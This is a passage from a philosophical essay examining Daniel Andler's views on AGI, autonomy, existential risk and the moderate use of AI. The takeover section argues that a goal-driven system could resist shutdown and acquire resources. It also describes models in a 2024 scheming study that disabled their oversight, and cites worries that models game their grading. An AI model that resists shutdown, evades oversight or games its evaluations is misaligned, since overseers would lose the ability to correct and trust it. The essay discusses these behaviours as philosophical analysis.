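The claim of a plateau is a forecast that new systems could prove wrong. Andler and Khamassi give some evidence against it. Reasoning models avoided many of the traps that had caught earlier models and could solve very difficult problems, notably in mathematics. Further successes of this kind would count against the critics, and also against Andler's 2023 warning that AI would stagnate without new ideas, unless such ideas had made the successes possible. They would be consistent with his forecast of consolidation, which allowed for better systems.

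A model that only produces text resembling reasoning might still discover something, since whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on how the system found it. Doubt about whether models really reason is a better reason to distrust a model's account of how it reached an answer than to conclude that it can't discover anything.

It also matters who posed the question. In the arrangement that Andler and Khamassi considered the most common in 2025, a mathematician chooses a range of mathematical objects, an AI system searches it for connections, and the mathematician explores the ones that look promising. This fits Andler's view, because the system only works on a problem that a person has set. But Andler and Khamassi also describe a more advanced arrangement, in which the system helps decide where to search and so does a little of the work that Andler reserves for people.

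Andler and Khamassi give a reason to expect failures on easy tasks to persist. They criticise AI researchers for treating language as the main seat of intelligence and the senses as an accessory, when people learn much of their common sense by handling things. For example, could a man who is 1.90 metres tall and weighs 120 kilograms carry a solid wooden table for eight by himself, with a ten-litre pot of water on top? Answering requires considering his strength, but also that a long table held by the middle is hard to keep level, so the pot would spill. A language model might learn this from text alone, since people have written a good deal about moving furniture. If models came to answer such questions reliably without handling anything, this part of the chapter would be wrong.

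Andler and Khamassi's view of professional work can also be tested, though not with an ordinary benchmark. They use radiology as an example: AI gives radiologists valuable tools, but the prediction that radiologists will disappear seems mistaken to them. An employer could test whether a model can do a job, rather than just pass an exam for it, by giving it tasks from the job and having experienced staff judge the results. If Andler and Khamassi are right, two models with the same benchmark scores might perform quite differently on those tasks.

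If the models fell short, Andler could use this as evidence about the present state of AI, but not as evidence that the two intelligences are incommensurable. Staff who find a model's work below the standard for employees have measured both on one scale, and a later model may meet that standard. If one did, Andler could reply that the staff still chose the tasks and the model only solved the problems it was set. That reply would be consistent, but then he could not use the earlier shortfall as evidence for his view either. Test scores also could not confirm or refute his claim that mastering every type of problem would not amount to human intelligence, or his rejection of D3, because a test consists of problems.

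### A "strange" super-powerful AI

Andler and Khamassi also ask what AI might become if it does not become human. They call an AI system super-powerful (*surpuissante*) if it goes far beyond today's systems, whether or not it resembles us. AGI would qualify under any of the three definitions. Sheer quantity would not be enough, however. A computer can alphabetize a trillion words, which no human could do in a lifetime of fewer than three billion seconds, but nobody considers this superior intelligence.

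They are most interested in the possibility of a system that clearly surpasses existing ones in some respect and works in a way we do not understand, but does not equal or surpass human intelligence as a whole. It might borrow biological mechanisms that have nothing to do with thinking, such as those that keep a cell's internal state stable. But they don't think anything so exotic is necessary. If AI continues on its present course for long enough, even without progressing indefinitely, it could become different in kind from what we have now. It would then be the "strange" intelligence that never passes through a human stage. They suggest that language models may be an early form of it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also expect people to look back on today's models as ancestors, but seem to assume that the descendants will resemble us.

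We would recognise such a system by the information or solutions it gave us, perhaps without our asking. These would turn out to be correct, but we could not have found them ourselves or imagine how the system had found them. Or we might not recognise it at all. In a variant that Andler and Khamassi credit to Bastien Guerry, companies install AI agents at every level of the software we use, until we no longer know where anything that reaches us through a computer comes from.

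A mathematical proof would fit this description only in part, even if mathematicians had looked for it for decades. A proof is easier to inspect than a migratory bird's navigation, because a reader can check why the result is true without knowing how the system found it. A system that produced correct medical treatments or economic forecasts without a proof would be much stranger.

Andler concedes less with this idea than he seems to, because he never claimed that AI would remain weak. But the idea does make his dispute over AGI less important. Many people who worry about AGI, or invest in it, care about what such a system could do and hardly at all about whether its intelligence is of the same kind as ours. They can accept everything he says about D2 and D3 and still worry or invest. Like the people who worry about AGI, Andler and Khamassi think we should prepare for super-powerful AI. But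 they think the fear that it would subjugate or eradicate us is exaggerated, largely because they find it hard to see how a machine could come to have ultimate goals of its own.

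## Autonomy, existential risk and when to use AI

Andler treats the question of whether a machine could have ultimate goals of its own as a question about autonomy. Andler and Khamassi explain the term with an "autonomous" submarine sent to recover an object from a wreck. The submarine works out its own route and how to retrieve the object. But its operator decided to launch it and chose what it would look for, and a programmer wrote the instructions it needs to move at all. The submarine has derived autonomy, which is the ability to choose the means to an end that someone else has set, whereas a system with original autonomy would also set the end.

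Roboticists use the word "autonomous" for machines that have only derived autonomy, meaning that any sub-goals they set serve a final goal chosen by the designer. Philosophers have objected to this usage for years, without success, on the grounds that a chess robot is not free to watch other people play instead. Derived autonomy can still allow a machine to make many decisions. A robot with the goal of becoming unbeatable at chess may "decide" to recharge its battery first, then practise handling the pieces, and only then play a game.

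### "Incoherent, dangerous and useless"

In the introduction to his 2023 book, Andler objects to the effort to bring AI systems ever closer to human intelligence and to give them as much autonomy as possible, and eventually complete autonomy. He calls this double aim incoherent, dangerous and useless. He considers it incoherent because human autonomy is a mystery, by which he means something beyond our understanding, so the idea of a robot with that kind of autonomy is unintelligible. It is dangerous because it can only lead to systems that are hard to understand and, by definition, even harder to control. It is useless because the systems that would help us are docile, powerful and versatile tools, not "pseudo-persons" with an inhuman form of cognition.

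Andler locates the danger in the attempt to build a fully autonomous robot, so the project can be dangerous even if the idea of such a robot is incoherent. Engineers who aim at complete autonomy will build systems with a great deal of derived autonomy along the way, and people may lose control of them.

The charge of uselessness is harder to reconcile with Andler's later chapter with Khamassi, where they argue that robots cannot learn difficult tasks without some freedom to explore. Suppose a robot has to get out of a large maze whose exit is to the north, and its designers reward it for getting closer to the exit. If the only way out begins with a long detour to the south, the reward penalises the robots that take it. Researchers have dealt with this by adding a bonus for any path that no robot has tried before.

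Khamassi thinks more autonomy of this kind could bring AI closer to AGI. Andler, who co-wrote the chapter, thinks AI is unlikely ever to reach AGI. He can accept what the maze example shows and still call *complete* autonomy useless, because the robot's designers still choose the exit as its goal. But exploring freely also makes a robot harder to predict, so the autonomy that makes it useful may also make it dangerous.

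### Does a takeover require original autonomy?

At the World Policy Conference in 2023, Andler called worry about existential risk misplaced. Existential risk here means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. His chapter with Khamassi gives a fuller argument that the fear of an AI takeover is exaggerated. To take over, an AI system would have to decide for itself to attack humanity or something we want to protect, which would require original autonomy. Andler and Khamassi argue that we struggle to give any substance to the idea of a machine with original autonomy, even though science fiction has made it familiar.

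One of Andler and Khamassi's own examples casts doubt on the claim that a takeover requires original autonomy. A roboticist wants a robot to move an object as fast as possible, and the robot throws it, which breaks it. The harm came from the roboticist leaving out constraints that anyone who grew up among people takes for granted, such as not breaking things, not bumping into others and not unplugging the computers in the room. Andler and Khamassi use the example to introduce the problem of alignment, which is how to make AI systems follow human values and intentions. They credit the AI researcher Stuart Russell with the point that the risk of misalignment grows with the autonomy we give a machine. Derived autonomy is enough to create this risk, since the robot broke the object while pursuing a goal the roboticist had set.

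The chess robot suggests how AI might go from breaking an object to taking over. It recharges its battery because it can't win games with a flat one. It would also be more likely to reach its goal if nobody could unplug it, and a sufficiently capable system might work that out. Russell and others have long argued that a system with almost any goal would have a similar reason to resist shutdown and acquire resources, even if nobody gave it a desire to survive or to rule.

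Alexander Meinke and colleagues had already seen something similar on a small scale in 2024. In *Frontier Models Are Capable of In-Context Scheming*, they gave language models a goal and let the models discover that their overseers wanted something different. In some tests, models disabled the oversight. Andler and Khamassi cite the paper only as evidence that models do not reliably follow the rules people impose on them. But it also counts against their argument about takeover, because the models were pursuing a goal the researchers had given them.

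A machine would still need original autonomy to turn on us out of ambition or resentment, as in many films. Original autonomy also matters for blame, since we hold the operator or the programmer, not the submarine, responsible if the submarine rams a diver. But many people who now worry about a takeover imagine a system that pursues far too literally something its makers asked for or rewarded by accident. Andler's argument does not address that possibility.

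The claim that we cannot make sense of a machine with original autonomy also has problems. If human autonomy is a mystery, it is hard to say what else could have it. Engineers also already build language models without understanding why they work. It is unclear, too, how original our own goals are, since nobody chooses to enjoy food or company. We call people autonomous partly because they can reflect on the desires that evolution and upbringing gave them, and sometimes reject them. Andler would presumably deny that a machine could reflect in this way on goals it got from training, but he would then have to rely again on his claims about life and personal stakes.

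Andler also concedes much to those who fear a loss of control. He and Khamassi write that the super-powerful AI they imagine would escape our control because we would not understand how it worked or what resources it drew on, though the risks would not necessarily be existential. Andler told Forestier that it may be impossible to control a very complex AI system in advance, because its "values" almost emerge from its complexity. He fears that people will blindly trust AI policy advice, and said this could lead them to hand over even nuclear deterrence. That could end in catastrophe even if no machine had set its own ultimate goals. The likelihood of such a catastrophe depends on how much power people hand over and whether they can take it back, and the distinction between original and derived autonomy does not help us estimate either.

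### Futurists and presentists

Andler also objects that the fear of takeover distracts people from more immediate dangers. In the last chapter of his book he contrasts "futurists", who worry about what a far more powerful AI might do one day, with "presentists", who worry about the harm AI does already. In their chapter, Andler and Khamassi lean towards the presentists, though they also want people to prepare for super-powerful AI. They mention military robots that have wounded or killed people by mistake and social media algorithms that amplify false and shocking content, neither of which requires general intelligence or much autonomy.

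They direct most of their anger at the few company heads who control AI. Among other things, they accuse large technology companies of closing their ethics teams, Meta of ignoring internal warnings about Instagram's effect on teenage girls' body image, and Google of dropping its own ban on using AI for weapons or surveillance. They end by asking whether the real existential threat is these individuals, who are determined to win the race whatever the consequences, rather than super-intelligent robots.

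It could easily be both. A company head who races ahead regardless is the person most likely to release a system that nobody can control, so a presentist who worries about concentrated power also has reason to worry about takeover. Andler and Khamassi offer no evidence that worrying about one distracts people from the other. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi looked for this effect in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. People who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about problems such as bias and misinformation. Legislators have limited time and may behave differently.

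### The French dispute over the alarm

Other French thinkers share Andler's suspicion of the people who raise the alarm about AI. One is Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist with whom Andler has debated AI since the 1980s. In Andler and Khamassi's summary, Ganascia's *Le mythe de la singularité* (2017) argues that the alarm serves both marketing and politics, because the heads of AI companies want to appear as indispensable experts to governments tempted to regulate them. Andler made a similar point to Forestier about Sam Altman of OpenAI, saying that Altman's warnings make him look a little like the most important human being in history. He also rejected the popular comparison of AI with the atomic bomb, because the bomb's danger was proven and obvious.

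Yann LeCun also dismisses the fear of takeover, but for almost the opposite reason. He told the BBC in June 2023 that people who expect AI to take over the world are projecting human nature onto machines. Unlike Andler, he believes that researchers can build machines with human-level intelligence, and he described a possible design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Such a machine would have drives, including something like curiosity, but its designers would fix the basic ones so that learning could not change them. LeCun's confidence therefore depends on designers choosing the right drives, and the robot that throws the object is a reason to doubt that they will.

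Some French groups take extreme risks very seriously. Pause IA campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. Revue Télécom (2026), a magazine for graduates of the engineering school Télécom Paris, published an interview with Maxime Fournes of Pause IA whose title calls for action now to keep AI under control. In September 2025, the Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA, a Paris non-profit, helped launch an appeal for governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI. Ganascia's explanation does not apply to these two groups, because neither sells AI.

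It does not fit some prominent warnings from outside France either. Forbes Australia ("'Sock puppets'", November 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, said at the same event that we do not know how to keep superintelligence under control. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The employees do have a stake in their companies, and rules can protect established firms from competitors. But asking for a slower pace is an unusual way to advertise, and these employees are not the company heads whom Ganascia and Andler have in mind.

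We cannot tell whether a danger is real from a company head's motives for publicising it, so we have to look at the reasons for believing in it. Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. This is a version of the problem with the thrown object, which Andler and Khamassi themselves take seriously.

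### Whether to use AI at all

Andler's proposals for using AI do not depend on who is right about takeover. He thinks AI ethicists usually start with the wrong question, which is how to introduce a system ethically. He considers it more basic to ask whether, when and under what conditions it is ethical to deploy AI at all, given its likely net contribution. He is lukewarm about ethics charters, and told Forestier that they are often pious catalogues and that people have to apply principles in situations that are very hard to foresee. He suggested that many ethical problems of AI should perhaps become branches of the ethics of medicine, education, justice or war.

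Andler's own general rule, the principle of moderation, is that we should use AI only when the benefits, all things considered, far outweigh the foreseeable drawbacks and dangers, and then only AI that is just powerful enough for the task. He told Renaissance Numérique, by way of comparison, that we do not go to the pharmacy and buy whatever is newest and most expensive in case it comes in useful. He distinguishes his rule from the precautionary principle, which calls for acting against a serious danger before there is proof of it. He likens it instead to subsidiarity, the principle, familiar from European Union law, that a higher authority steps in only when a lower one cannot do the job well enough. By analogy, people should keep doing a task themselves unless there is a strong case for using AI, even if the AI system's worst fault is that nobody needs it.

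Where there is a strong case for using AI, Andler wants engineers to build teams of people and AI systems in which people lead "by construction". Otherwise, he expects people to give up the leading role out of habit, laziness and pressure to be productive. A hospital could, for example, use software that shows its reading of a scan only after the radiologist has entered her own, though it would have to accept that this takes longer. Andler also wants AI systems to have built-in safeguards against misuse, so the tools he calls docile would sometimes have to refuse their users' requests.

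His statements on regulation since 2024 are not easy to reconcile. In December 2024 he gave a talk whose title says that AI governance must rest mostly on soft law, "but not the one we have". Soft law consists of standards, codes of conduct and recommendations that are not legally binding. Eleven days later, at the World Policy Conference in Abu Dhabi, Andler (2024) said that governments could have imposed a total ban from the start on technologies that help create false identities. He compared their effect on trust to the effect of nuclear weapons on biological survival, although he had called the nuclear analogy misleading for AI in general. Earlier that year he had told Renaissance Numérique, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that people who pass off artificial systems as real people belong in prison, like counterfeiters. In their chapter, Andler and Khamassi complain that even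 Europe's rules for AI are not very binding.

Perhaps Andler wants bans for the few uses that destroy trust and soft law for most of the rest. He said in Abu Dhabi that debates about AI are more productive when they stick to one domain, such as medicine or education. But AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner, are hard to assign to either category of regulation. In Abu Dhabi he listed them among the things AI can realistically do that may well be toxic. By the Paris conference of January 2026, where he gave the closing talk, he was recommending close monitoring. A companion that openly presents itself as a machine is not a counterfeit person, and it may do some people good. The conference programme, Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne's *IA compagnons* (2026), included a session on therapeutic uses.

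### The principle in a classroom

Andler would oppose a French lycée giving its pupils an AI assistant that writes first drafts of essays for them to improve. He told Renaissance Numérique that students learn to think when they write the first draft, and that those who never start from a blank page lose the ability, like a muscle they don't use. The AI drafts would spare pupils some anxiety and might lead to better essays, but these benefits hardly outweigh the loss of practice in thinking.

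However, Andler also wants pupils to be "bilingual", able to work both with and without technology, because they will have to compete with people who use AI and because tools sometimes fail. The school could therefore choose an assistant that comments on pupils' finished essays without rewriting them. The teacher cannot give thirty-five pupils detailed comments by the next morning, so the assistant would clearly help, and the pupils would still do the thinking. This seems to be the kind of use Andler has in mind.

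The principle leaves several things undecided. A pupil who has never managed to begin an essay might learn more from correcting a machine's draft than from handing in nothing, and Andler does not explain how to weigh her interests against those of the rest of the class. He also does not say who should decide. Subsidiarity would favour the teacher, who knows the pupils, but those pupils will sit the same examinations as pupils whose teachers decided otherwise. The requirement that AI be "just powerful enough" is also awkward, because the assistant that comments on essays may well be the same language model as the one that drafts them, with different instructions, and a less powerful model would probably give worse comments. The school would do better to limit what the model does than how powerful it is.

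Besides, the pupils can use ChatGPT at home, so the teacher could follow the principle and still receive thirty-five essays that began as ChatGPT drafts. Moderation works best when whoever practises it also controls whether others use the system. An AI company that held back while its rivals carried on would face much the same problem, and the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked for an international effort rather than restraint by one company.
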